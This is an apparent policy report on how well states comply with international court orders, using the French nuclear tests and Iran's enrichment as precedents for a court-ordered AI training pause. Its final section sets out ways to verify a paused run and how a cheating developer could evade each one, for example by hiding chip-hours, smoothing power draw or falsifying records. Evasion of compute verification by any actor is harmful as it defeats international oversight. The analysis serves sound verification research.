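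Russian courts had granted bail to most of the 30 detainees just before the order (Hogan, 2013). They could not leave Russia until after an amnesty in December, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Sochi. The ship stayed in Murmansk for more than six months after the order (The Moscow Times, *Russia Releases Greenpeace's Arctic Sunrise Ship*, 2014). Arbitrators later held that Russia had broken the order, and in 2017 they awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million in damages. The two governments settled the matter in 2019.

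The other case began in November 2018, when Russia fired on and captured three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and detained the 24 men on board. Russia argued that the incident involved military activities, which it had excluded from the tribunal's jurisdiction. The report *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2024) lists this among the main legal issues. ITLOS provisionally accepted jurisdiction and, on 25 May 2019, ordered Russia to release the vessels and the men immediately.

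The men went home on 7 September in a prisoner exchange, 105 days after the order. Ukraine got the ships back on 18 November, when Russia said its investigators no longer needed them. Ukraine's navy complained that fittings, including the toilets, had been removed.

Russia seems to have disobeyed both orders, because it did not release the people and ships promptly, though a researcher who checked only whether they eventually got home would count both orders as obeyed. The orders may still have contributed to the releases. An amnesty or a prisoner exchange lets a government end an embarrassing dispute without admitting that a foreign court was right. But Ukraine's newly elected president wanted an exchange, and Russia was about to host the Olympics, so both releases might well have happened without any order.

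Compliance with final rulings under the law of the sea looks excellent by comparison. Webb counts 15 such rulings, and states appear to have complied with all but one, usually quite quickly. She suggests this may be because the disputes are often technical and about a single issue. The exception is the 2016 award in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea, which China called "null and void".

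### Deportations, prisons and hangings

The European Court of Human Rights publishes how many provisional measures it grants and refuses, but not how often states obey them. In 2005 its judges said that states very rarely refused to comply. That is plausible for most of these measures, which ask a government to postpone one person's removal from the country, as Britain did in the Rwanda case.

Governments that normally obey the court have still made exceptions, mostly for people they considered dangerous:

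- Turkey extradited two men to Uzbekistan in 1999.
- Italy deported several terrorism suspects to Tunisia in the late 2000s.
- Britain handed two prisoners to Iraq at the end of 2008, arguing that its legal authority to hold them was about to run out.
- Belgium extradited a convicted terrorist, Nizar Trabelsi, to the United States in 2013.

In 2021 Russia refused outright to obey an order from the European Court of Human Rights to free the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison three years later. Belgium lacked places for asylum seekers and often obeyed the court's many orders to house them only after long delays. Most governments that received such orders had accepted the court's power for decades, and obeying an order about one man required them to give up far less than halting an AI project would.

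No good overall compliance rate exists for the Inter-American Court either. Beamguard reports that the court's orders about prisons have often led to better conditions, but that compliance in such cases is hard to measure. In one of the clearest refusals, Trinidad and Tobago hanged Joey Ramiah in June 1999 while the court's order protecting him was in force.

### What obeyed orders have in common

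Whether a state obeys seems to depend most on how much it would lose by obeying. Australia lost very little by keeping some documents in a sealed envelope, whereas Russia would have had to abandon a war on which its president had staked his rule. States are also more likely to obey an order to do, or hold off from, a single act. A government can postpone an execution without changing its policy on the death penalty, but protecting the Rohingya would have required Myanmar to change its army's behavior over a period of years.

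The American executions do not fit this explanation well. Each order named the prisoners and required only a delay, yet Virginia, Arizona and Texas all carried out executions anyway. Webb thinks domestic institutions strongly influence compliance, and in the Texas case President Bush wanted the state's courts to comply but could not compel them after *Medellín*.

Precise wording leaves a state fewer excuses for disobeying an order. A 2022 judgment required Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan fishing boats. Webb describes how Colombian officials said their navy could stay in the area because the judges had never ordered it to leave. But precision does not give a state a reason to obey. Russia disobeyed a 2022 order that was about as clear as an order can be, and Venezuela used the exact wording of its order to find a way around it.

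States sometimes obey an order even after fighting has broken out. Burkina Faso and Mali had just fought a short war, and Cambodia and Thailand had exchanged artillery fire. In both cases the judges told both sides to withdraw, so neither had to do so alone, and other countries in the region helped them agree on how. Most of the states that ignored orders about armed conflict were winning, or thought they were.

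Dependence on allies should also make a state more likely to obey, but probably only when those allies want the order obeyed. When the ICJ issued its first order over Gaza, Alexianu expected pressure to work better on Israel than it had on Russia, because Israel cares about its reputation and relies on Western support. There were some early signs that it was working, such as a warning from Israel's attorney general just before the hearings that calls for intentional harm to civilians might be criminal. Yet Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel did not comply with any of the three orders that followed, although Israel says that it has met its obligations. Israel's most important ally was the least willing to press it through the UN.

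### Why the percentages are soft

The ICJ has issued too few orders to give a precise compliance rate. Judge Sebutinde of the court, in *Dialogue with Legal Practitioners*, counted 20 orders on provisional measures between LaGrand and the time she spoke. If states had obeyed ten of the 20, the usual margin of error would run from about 30 to 70 per cent. The real uncertainty is wider, because that margin assumes that the orders are independent of each other. The court issued three orders against Israel in five months and has issued five in Armenia's case against Azerbaijan, so counting orders rather than cases counts the same government's attitude several times.

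Orders also tend to come from difficult disputes, because friendly states usually settle urgent problems without going to court. If a state does go to court and the other side makes a convincing promise, as Senegal did about Hissène Habré, the judges see no need for an order, and the compliance statistics don't count the case as a success.

In 2022, Italian courts were about to let victims of Nazi crimes enforce their claims against German property in Rome, including cultural institutes. Germany sued Italy at the ICJ on 29 April and asked for provisional measures. The next day Italy created a fund to pay the victims, and Germany withdrew its request within a week. The request may have achieved more than many orders do, but a table of orders would also omit this case because the court never issued one.

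Partial compliance also makes the compliance rate hard to measure. Cambodia and Thailand left the temple, but a year late. Myanmar did issue directives to its officials, but these were plainly not enough. One researcher may count a state as compliant if it does most of what an order requires, while another may require all of it. With so few cases, that choice alone could change the rate by 20 percentage points.

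Coincidence can make the record of compliance look better than it is. The three Mexicans protected by the 2003 order had no execution dates, so they might have survived until the 2004 judgment anyway. The 2008 order covered five men, and Texas executed one of them on his scheduled date. Both orders required the same thing of the United States, but the second was a much better test of whether it would obey because an execution was scheduled.

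The rate understates how well the procedure works by leaving out promises and settlements, and overstates it by counting coincidental compliance. "About half" fairly describes what happened after past orders, but it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a state will obey the next one.

### Whether an ignored order does any good

Some scholars think compliance is the wrong measure, or at least not the only one. Yuval Shany argues in *Assessing the effectiveness of international courts* that courts should be judged by how well they achieve the goals set for them. Alexianu applies a similar idea to the first Gaza order and finds three uses for it besides an immediate change in Israel's behaviour. It adds to international pressure, gives both sides some idea of how strong their cases are, and restates important rules in public.

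The evidence that orders bring pressure on states is the easiest to examine. Ramsden and Jiang (2022), in *The Dialogic Function of ICJ Provisional Measures Decisions*, studied how UN bodies responded to orders from the International Court of Justice. After Iran ignored the order to free the American hostages, the Security Council deplored this and threatened further measures. The Soviet Union then vetoed sanctions, and Iran held the hostages for another year. In April 1993, eight days after the court ordered Yugoslavia to prevent genocide in Bosnia, the Council passed a resolution about the assault on Srebrenica. Two years later, Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 men and boys there. Ramsden and Jiang conclude that orders have prompted action at the UN, but that this effect has been "far from consistent".

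People in other countries can also cite an order when they challenge their own governments. Human rights groups in the Netherlands had sued to stop their government from supplying aircraft parts to Israel, and Alexianu thought the ICJ's Gaza order might help them. In February 2024, a Dutch appeal court told the government to stop the exports. The case rested mainly on the Netherlands' own duties as an arms exporter, so it is hard to know how much the ICJ's order contributed.

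Garay and colleagues worry that if states see others ignore orders without consequences, they may stop relying on the court to settle disputes peacefully. Beamguard adds that states' use of the court as a political stage could erode confidence in it. So far, states have kept asking for orders, and the court issued eight in the year to July 2024, almost as many as in its first fifty years. That may mean that states still trust the court, or only that an order is good publicity even when nobody expects the other side to obey.

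Slow pressure may be useful in a border dispute or a long war. Ukraine's foreign ministry has said that Russia will one day have to comply with the court's rulings to rejoin the "family of civilised nations". That is a reasonable hope for territory and compensation, but late compliance would not help with a model whose weights are already public. For an AI pause, the indirect effects are useful mainly if they come within days or make the next developer more cautious.

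### The closest match for an AI order

An order to halt the most advanced training run in the United States or China would most resemble the orders that states have ignored. The government would probably see the project as vital to its security and think stopping would help its rival. The order would also require it to give up a continuing policy rather than postpone a single act. The cases closer in subject to AI development are France's nuclear tests and Iran's uranium enrichment, and neither country stopped when an international body first demanded it.

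The records of the United States and China suggest the same. The ICJ has issued provisional measures against the United States in six cases. In 1984 it told the United States to respect Nicaragua's sovereignty, but the United States kept supporting the rebels there. Three other cases ended in executions that the court had tried to prevent. In 2018 the court ordered the United States to lift restrictions on medicine, food and aircraft parts for Iran, and Washington announced the same day that it was leaving the treaty on which Iran had relied. Only the 2003 order about the three Mexicans looks like a success, and that may have been luck. China has never received such an order from the ICJ, but it rejected the South China Sea award, which is not encouraging.

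Some differences favour obedience to a pause order. A 30-day pause is much shorter and easier to reverse than giving up a war, and a clear order would leave little room for argument about what had to stop. Several heads of American AI companies have also said they want development to slow down, whereas no Russian general was asking for an order to stop the war. If the order halted American and Chinese runs together, it would be more like the two border withdrawals, where neither side had to stop alone. But those agreements involved much weaker states, and troops are easier to see than computations.

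Governments are more likely to obey a modest order. A government might well agree to keep one model's weights private for a month, particularly if the developer had no plans to publish them. That would resemble the case of Australia's sealed documents, but as with the Mexicans in 2003, it would be hard to tell whether the order had made any difference.

Past cases are fairly strong evidence that leading states would probably not obey an order for a full halt, but weak evidence of how unlikely they would be to obey. These states have seldom given up something they considered vital because an international court told them to, so putting the chance of compliance at one in two would be too optimistic. A dozen or so loosely similar cases cannot show whether the real chance is one in five or one in fifty, and none of them involved a technology that its own developers had publicly described as potentially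 catastrophic.

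## Two orders to stop a dangerous technology

The closest precedents for halting an AI project by international order are the orders to stop France's nuclear tests and Iran's uranium enrichment. Both governments regarded the work as vital to their security and continued it. France stopped testing in the atmosphere about fifteen months after the order, once it could test underground. Iran accepted limits after seven years, when other governments no longer insisted that it end all enrichment.

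### Fallout in the South Pacific

France began testing nuclear weapons in French Polynesia in 1966, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 2,500 nautical miles from New Zealand. It exploded them in the open air, and the wind spread radioactive particles across the southern hemisphere. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Australia requested provisional measures the same day, and New Zealand did so five days later.

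France refused to take part. On 16 May its ambassador delivered a letter stating that the court was "manifestly not competent" and asking it to drop the case. France had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1966, but not for disputes about national defence. The applicants also relied on a 1928 treaty about settling disputes, which France said had lapsed with the end of the League of Nations. The judges heard only the two applicants in late May.

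The court ruled on 22 June, by eight votes to six. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Interim Protection* (1973), France had pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers considered the fallout harmless. The judges replied only that the information before them, including UN scientific reports, did not rule out irreparable damage from the fallout. An applicant with one leaked AI test result could probably meet that standard, but the court has since added the plausibility condition. One dissenter, Louis Ignacio-Pinto, asked how the court could take away France's right to act on its own territory merely because Australia wished it.

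Australia had wanted France to stop all atmospheric tests, but the judges told France to avoid tests "causing the deposit of radio-active fall-out" on Australia. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France), Interim Protection* (1973) used the same words for New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue and the Tokelau Islands. France could therefore comply by testing underground, without giving up nuclear weapons. Australian and New Zealand scientists could check compliance by collecting samples at home.

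France tested in the atmosphere again in July and August 1973, and from June to September 1974. New Zealand told the court that it had found fallout from these tests on its territory and called this a "clear breach" of the order. In January 1974 France also withdrew from the 1928 treaty and cancelled its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, so that no state could use either to bring a new case against it.

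### A promise that ended the case

On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". New Zealand's lawyer told the judges that France was offering, at most, that "in her own time she will cease to disregard an existing Order".

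France was in a hurry to finish. Disclose (2021), a French investigative news organisation, found an internal report on the 1974 tests that admitted the balance between safety and the timetable had nearly broken down. On 17 July France exploded a bomb called Centaure, and the cloud drifted over Tahiti.

The French statements became firmer over the following months. The president said on 25 July that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975, and agreed that he had left out the qualification about the normal course of events. New Zealand's prime minister still did not see these statements as a real assurance.

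In *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to, even if no other state accepts the promise. France had bound itself in this way to stop its tests, which was what New Zealand wanted, so the claim "no longer has any object". The court reached the same result in Australia's case. It never decided whether the tests were illegal or whether France had broken the court's earlier order, which lapsed on the day of the judgment.

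The court did say that New Zealand could come back if the basis of the 1974 judgment changed. New Zealand tried in 1995, when France resumed underground testing after a three-year break. The court refused by twelve votes to three, as Kelly reported for Reuters, because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

This means that a president who publicly promised to keep an AI model's weights private might create a binding duty, even while denying that any court had jurisdiction. But a developer could keep such a promise and still shift to dangerous work that it did not cover.

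### Why France went underground

NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, credits continuing protests. Greenpeace boats had delayed the 1972 tests by several weeks, and in 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test site with a cabinet minister on board. But earlier opposition had not stopped the tests. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2025), the record of a French parliamentary inquiry, mentions polls from 1966 in which 51 per cent of respondents opposed testing in the Pacific and about 35 per cent supported it.

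Technology seems to explain the timing better. Thomas Fraise, who studies nuclear secrecy, told the inquiry that France did not know how to test underground in the Pacific when it left its Algerian sites. It could have waited until it learned how, but he thinks it wanted a nuclear force as quickly as possible, perhaps to make the choice irreversible. In September 1974 the French foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France's nuclear technology had advanced far enough for the programme to continue underground, according to the International Court of Justice's judgment that year.

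Moving its nuclear tests underground was expensive for France, since each one cost more than four times as much as a test in the atmosphere. The government was presumably paying for less fallout and less trouble. The historian Jean-Marc Regnault recalls in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2025) that the move did help President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who took office in May 1974, win over some opponents of testing.

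The order probably had little effect on when France stopped, since France ended its atmospheric tests only when it had a substitute. The court case may have had more effect on France's promise. According to The Press' *No test assurance* (1974), officials spent many hours on the wording of one sentence about atmospheric tests, while the French government kept the option of holding more if the military insisted. The officials might not have taken such care if they had thought the case irrelevant, although they could equally have been thinking of press coverage.

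France's weapons programme did not slow down. The Nuclear Weapons Databook Project, an American research effort, counted 44 French atmospheric tests in the Pacific from 1966 to 1974, about five a year, and 111 underground tests there from 1975 to 1988, about eight a year. The order was meant to keep fallout off other countries, and France eventually achieved that, but the court did not stop France from developing better bombs.

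### A voluntary suspension in Iran

Centrifuges are fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment while they negotiated.

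The two sides soon disagreed about what "suspend" meant. Iran stopped feeding uranium into its centrifuges but kept building more of them. In February 2004 it agreed to stop making and assembling parts too, but three private workshops continued, which Iran blamed on contract disputes. In June it withdrew that part of the promise. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 listed the activities that had to stop, from making centrifuge parts to converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.

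Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted and sealed the parts at the workshops Iran had declared. A broken seal would show somebody had used the equipment. At Natanz they used both seals and cameras. Iran wanted to keep 20 sets of parts for research, but eventually let the inspectors point cameras at those as well. The seals and cameras worked well for equipment the inspectors knew about, but could not rule out a workshop Iran had never declared.

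The suspension lasted until August 2005. That March, Iran had proposed to start with 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans wanted it to have none. They offered trade and help with nuclear power if Iran would give up enrichment for many years. Iran rejected the offer and removed the seals from its conversion plant at Isfahan while inspectors watched. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Iran justified this by reminding the IAEA that the suspension had been voluntary. It resumed enrichment research at Natanz in January 2006.

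### Resolution 1696 and the years of defiance

On 31 July 2006 the Security Council used its power under Article 40 to make it compulsory for Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. The vote was fourteen to one, with Qatar against (United Nations, *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August*, 2006). The Council gave Iran one month to comply and told the IAEA to check that it had (UN Security Council, Resolution 1696, 2006). The demand included research and development (IAEA, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons safeguards agreement*, 2006), so Iran could not keep a small experimental plant running.

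In June the five permanent members and Germany had also offered Iran help with modern reactors, guaranteed fuel and better trade if it suspended enrichment. Iran replied that it would talk but would not suspend first. It argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised its "inalienable right" to nuclear energy and that a peaceful programme threatened nobody. The Carnegie Endowment had good legal grounds for considering that argument hollow once the Council had issued a binding demand, but Iran kept enriching.

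On the day of the deadline, inspectors reported that Iran had not suspended the work. The Council did not agree on its first sanctions until 23 December, almost four months later. It added three more rounds over the next few years, but Iran kept installing centrifuges.

| Date | Centrifuges (approximate) |
|---|---|
| August 2006 | 164 in the main test group |
| November 2007 | 3,000 |
| November 2009 | 8,700 installed, fewer than half enriching |
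| November 2013 | 19,000 installed, about half enriching |
| January 2016, under the nuclear deal | 6,100 installed, 5,060 enriching |

In November 2013, seven years and four months after Resolution 1696, Iran agreed to an interim deal with the same six powers. It stopped enriching above 5 per cent and installed no more centrifuges, in return for access to some of its frozen money and a partial easing of sanctions. The full agreement of July 2015 limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges for ten years, and capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for fifteen years. Iran shipped most of its existing stock to Russia.

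Supporters of sanctions point out that American and European restrictions on oil and banking had badly damaged Iran's economy by 2013, and that Iranian voters had just elected a president who promised to get the restrictions lifted. Others credit compromise, because Iran had lived with some sanctions for years and agreed only once the six powers accepted that it would keep some enrichment. Both probably helped produce the agreement. Iran would have had less reason to negotiate if it could have sold its oil, but it had already turned down several offers that required it to stop enrichment completely.

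Defiance also improved Iran's bargaining position. In 2005 it proposed starting with 3,000 centrifuges. It went on to build 19,000, and in 2015 it got 5,060 by agreeing to remove most of them. This comparison somewhat overstates Iran's gain, since the 3,000 were only to be a first stage and sanctions had cost it many billions of dollars. But an AI developer could learn the same lesson and keep training until it had a finished model to bargain with.

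### What happened after the deal

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons normally use. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

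Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In late August Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the 2015 deal that restored UN sanctions at the end of September. The clause also revived Resolution 1696, so Western governments consider Iran bound again by the demand it first refused in 2006. Iran, Russia and China reject this.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But by 19 November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country could account for the highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

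Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The strikes damaged the programme far more than Resolution 1696 did, but they left other governments knowing less about what remained. An attack on a data centre could leave similar doubt about what survived, since a copy of a checkpoint is much easier to hide than a stock of uranium.

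### Offers and substitutes

| | French atmospheric tests | Iranian enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered a halt | ICJ, at the request of two states | Security Council |
| What outsiders could observe | Explosions and distant fallout, but not doses near the site | Work at declared plants, but not at secret ones |
| What continuing gained | A better-tested nuclear force | Expertise, bargaining power and the option of a bomb |
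| What stopping would bring | Better relations with Australia and New Zealand | Reactors, fuel and trade in 2006, then sanctions relief and limited enrichment |

In each case the body giving the order had more legal authority than practical influence. Australia and New Zealand could offer France almost nothing that it wanted more than a nuclear force. The states negotiating with Iran could offer much more, but for years they set a condition that Iran would not accept. France and Iran both changed course when they could do so without abandoning their whole programmes.

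An AI order could allow a similar substitute, such as a smaller model or a training run that continues in a secure facility with outside monitors. But if the fear was that the developer would lose control of the model during training, there might be no safe substitute. The government would then have to give up what it wanted, which neither France nor Iran agreed to do.

### How far the likeness to AI goes

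A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide. Fraise told the French inquiry that the wind carries the secrets of such tests, and that even Sweden had equipment to collect them. The harm near the site was easier to conceal, because France's atomic energy commission and army controlled the measurements there. In 1969, the local intelligence chief asked to be told whenever a foreign scientist planned to visit, to prevent independent sampling.

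Outsiders would struggle to detect a training run or recognise its danger. They can see a data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they can't tell from this which model the chips are training. Iran's declared plants are a better comparison than Mururoa, because checking them depended on access. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers or to do forbidden training, whereas a sealed centrifuge has no other use.

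The French and Iranian governments also ran their own programmes, so each could have stopped by changing its own policy. In the United States, while private companies build the leading models, the president might lack the legal power to halt them. Iran's three workshops suggest that even a government with few legal limits on its power can use contractors as a convenient excuse. But a government may find it less humiliating to stop a private company than to cancel a national project.

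Competition makes the comparison less favourable. France had already fallen behind the United States and the Soviet Union, and a few months' delay would not have let a rival overtake it. Iran had no close competitor in a race to enrich uranium. A leading AI developer has several close competitors, and an order against it alone would mostly help them. There is some hope for a joint halt, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere. However, France and China refused to join, and the three signatories could still test underground.

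France eventually stopped atmospheric testing, but the same delay would be far too long for AI. France carried out its first test after the order within about a month, and ended atmospheric testing over a year after that. A developer could complete five consecutive 90-day training runs in the fifteen months between the order and the end of testing. Late limits were still useful in Iran because centrifuges take years to build and inspectors can watch a country dismantle them or ship out its uranium. A late limit on AI could stop a developer from training another model, but inspectors could not be sure that the developer had given up every copy of the models it already had.

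France is most like the two leading AI powers in having a veto in the Security Council. Australia and New Zealand had to go to court because France could have blocked any resolution against it, and when France ignored the court, they had no way to make the Council act. Iran had no veto, and the Council could order it to stop because Russia and China did not block the resolution. Iran's case is therefore a better guide to how the great powers would treat a smaller country's AI project.

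The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. The old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to pauses by stopping a training run after a serious warning unless the members voted to let it continue. The United States and China would both have to accept this rule before either knew whose run would trigger it, whereas the permanent members accepted the 2015 clause for sanctions on another country.

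## Checking that the work has stopped

Even if Japan accepted an order to pause the training run, Canada would want proof that the developer had stopped. International courts have no inspectors of their own, so they mostly rely on reports from the government that received the order. Outsiders have more direct ways to check on a data centre, but few are ready for use against a government determined to cheat.

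### What courts ask governments to report

Until 2020 the International Court of Justice had no regular procedure for following up its orders. Under a rule announced in its *Adoption d'un nouvel article 11 de la résolution visant la pratique interne* (2020), the court now elects three of its judges to a monitoring committee whenever it orders provisional measures. Judges who share a nationality with either side can't sit on it, nor can the extra judges the parties choose for the case. The committee examines what the two sides send it, reports to the full court and recommends what to do next, but only the full court can make decisions.

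The court has also changed its rule on compliance reports. Since 1978, Article 78 of its rules had let it ask the parties for information about how they were carrying out an order, but it almost never published their answers. Under the amended version, which came into force on 2 February 2026, the court can demand a report by a set date. It must publish all or part of the report as soon as possible after hearing the parties' views, but may keep the report private if a party objects.

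Völkerrechtsblog's *The New Compliance Monitoring Powers of the International Court of Justice* (2026) argues that a state should not be able to keep its report secret just by objecting to publication. But the court has never published written pleadings against a party's express wishes, and a government would almost certainly object to publishing details of its leading AI developer's chips and security. The court could black out the sensitive parts, but those might be the parts that outside experts most need to read.

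The rules of ITLOS, the law of the sea tribunal, require each party to report on its compliance as soon as possible, without waiting for a request. In recent cases the tribunal has put these reports on its website. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also lets the people protected by an order comment on the state's report, and it can call a hearing or seek information elsewhere. In 2016 a court delegation visited Curado, an overcrowded Brazilian prison covered by one of its orders. A similar visit to a data centre would be less useful, because servers look much the same whatever they are computing.

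### Myanmar's twelve reports

In January 2020, the ICJ ordered Myanmar to prevent genocide against the Rohingya, restrain its forces and preserve evidence. Myanmar also had to report after four months and then every six months until the judgment. *UN court's emergency measures in Rohingya case* described this reporting requirement as one of the most unusual parts of the order. Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar updates top UN court on measures to protect Rohingya* (2020) reported that Myanmar had filed its first report that May, but nobody had published the details.

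The public could not read the reports until 12 January 2026, when the final hearings opened and the court released all twelve, almost 1,600 pages in total, with The Gambia's comments on each. Twelve reports had fallen due by then, so Myanmar had kept filing even after its army seized power in 2021. A year before the release, a Rohingya organisation had accused the armed forces of continuing acts of genocide in breach of the order, in *The Genocide Never Stopped* (2025).

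The International Court of Justice did not rule on whether Myanmar had obeyed its order until the final judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), almost seven years later. The judgment assesses compliance measure by measure. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes there, summarises the outcome in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. According to this summary, the court found that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation, even though it had submitted a full set of reports.

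In December 2019, The Gambia asked for an additional order giving UN investigators access to Myanmar, but the court did not include one (International Court of Justice, 2020). The IIMM instead worked from outside Myanmar and gave both sides a selection of its material, including 40 detailed witness statements. The judges gave considerable weight to those statements and to six of the IIMM's analytical reports.

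The judgment also requires Myanmar to report within two years on what it has done to let displaced Rohingya return. A week after the judgment, the country's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, said his government would not comply with the "inappropriate" parts of it, according to AFP's *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026).

A restarted training run could be harder to prove than the burning of villages, which witnesses could describe years later. The developer could delete most traces of the run in minutes, and the host government's reports might never mention it.

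### Three claims about a paused run

A developer that says it has obeyed could be making any of three claims:

- The data centre is idle.
- This particular run has stopped, although the data centre is still doing other work.
- No copy of the model is running or training anywhere else.

Inspectors can fairly easily check whether a data centre is idle. Confirming that one particular run has stopped requires some knowledge of what the chips are computing. Nobody can fully prove that no other copy of the model is in use, because that would require knowing about every suitable computer in the world.

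The table lists the main methods. The detection times are rough estimates that assume the equipment and access are already in place.

| Method | What it observes | Time to notice a breach | How a cheat could defeat it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Number and location of declared chips | Hours with cameras, months with occasional visits | Smuggle chips or fail to declare them | Inspections could start now, but no international registry exists |
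| Power and heat readings | How hard a site is working | Minutes with a meter | Use permitted work as cover | Yes |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Days to weeks | Use small or ordinary-looking sites | Yes |
| Network monitoring | Data passing between groups of chips | Minutes | Train with little communication | Partly |
| Workload records | What each chip was doing | Days | Falsify or omit entries | Developers keep logs, but no trusted way to check them exists |
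| Security features on chips | A chip's location or its work | Seconds to hours | Tamper with the chip or steal its secret key | Mostly in development |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and secret plans | Unpredictable | Tell very few people | Yes |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed most of these methods on the assumption that a powerful state might cheat. They concluded that most of the methods were years from being ready, but they were still fairly optimistic because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector standing beside a server can confirm its location without a special chip that reports it.

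### An idle data centre

A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. Idle chips draw perhaps a tenth as much. A meter on the site's supply would show the drop within minutes, and a rise if the developer restarted the run. Inspectors would also have to look for private generators, whose output would not appear on the grid company's meter.

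Most of that electricity turns into heat, which some satellites can measure. Two American Landsat satellites carry heat sensors, and one of them passes over a given place about every eight days. Each pixel in their heat images covers an area about 100 metres across, which may be detailed enough to show that a huge building has gone cold. Clouds can block the view, and a developer could cheat between passes.

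Ordinary satellite photographs are better for finding large data centres than for checking what is running inside them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since a developer could combine several groups of about 5,000 chips for one large run.

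Power readings are much less useful if the order lets the site do other work. The draft order against Japan allows services on the developer's other models to continue, so the site's power use might hardly change when training stops. Training sometimes has a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Meta's power use swung by tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3. But a developer can smooth out those swings, and Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone would probably not expose a state trying to hide a run. The readings would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of work looked like on that site's meters.

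A court could make checking easier by requiring the chips used for the run to stand idle for the first three days, while other services moved to other machines. This would cost $14.4 million in the example of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. It might be worth the money, because it would give Canada a clear answer while inspectors prepared to check more complicated claims.

### One stopped run among other work

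Once the site resumes other work, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. One approach is for the developer to record every job and how many chip-hours it used. Inspectors check the records and work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Inspectors can test an entry in the developer's records by repeating part of the job. For a permitted training run, they would start from one saved checkpoint, use the declared code and data, and check whether they reached roughly the next checkpoint. If they did not, the developer would have to explain the difference. But the developer could also leave a job out of the records, so inspectors need an independent count of the chips and their working hours.

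The records would have to account for almost every chip-hour. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in thirty days, so its operator could hide a run of that size if the records left 0.4 per cent of those hours unexplained.

Continuing the original run on all the chips would be easier to catch, because one day of it would use about 3.3 per cent of the month's chip-hours. Suppose the developer disguised that day as permitted work, and inspectors repeated randomly chosen blocks of equal size. If repeating a false block always exposed it, 100 checks would catch the developer about 97 per cent of the time. For the smaller run of 10^24 operations, 100 checks would succeed only about 32 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 770 to reach 95 per cent.

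The repeated jobs would have to run in a data centre that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Japan would fear that the inspectors' computers leaked the developer's code, and Canada would fear that Japan had rigged those computers.

Limiting network connections avoids the need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Answering questions in text needs little outside communication, but ordinary training across many groups requires exchanging huge updates every few seconds. A connection of one megabit a second could carry about 20,000 English words each second. Sending a single full update for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B over it would take 75 days, as would stealing the model's weights.

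Inspectors could install such limits with fairly small changes to existing equipment, but would have to keep watching the cables. The limits would not stop all training. One group of 128 chips could do 10^23 operations by itself in about nine days, which might be enough to give a finished model new abilities. Developers are also finding ways to exchange smaller updates less often, and somebody could carry the data out on a disk.

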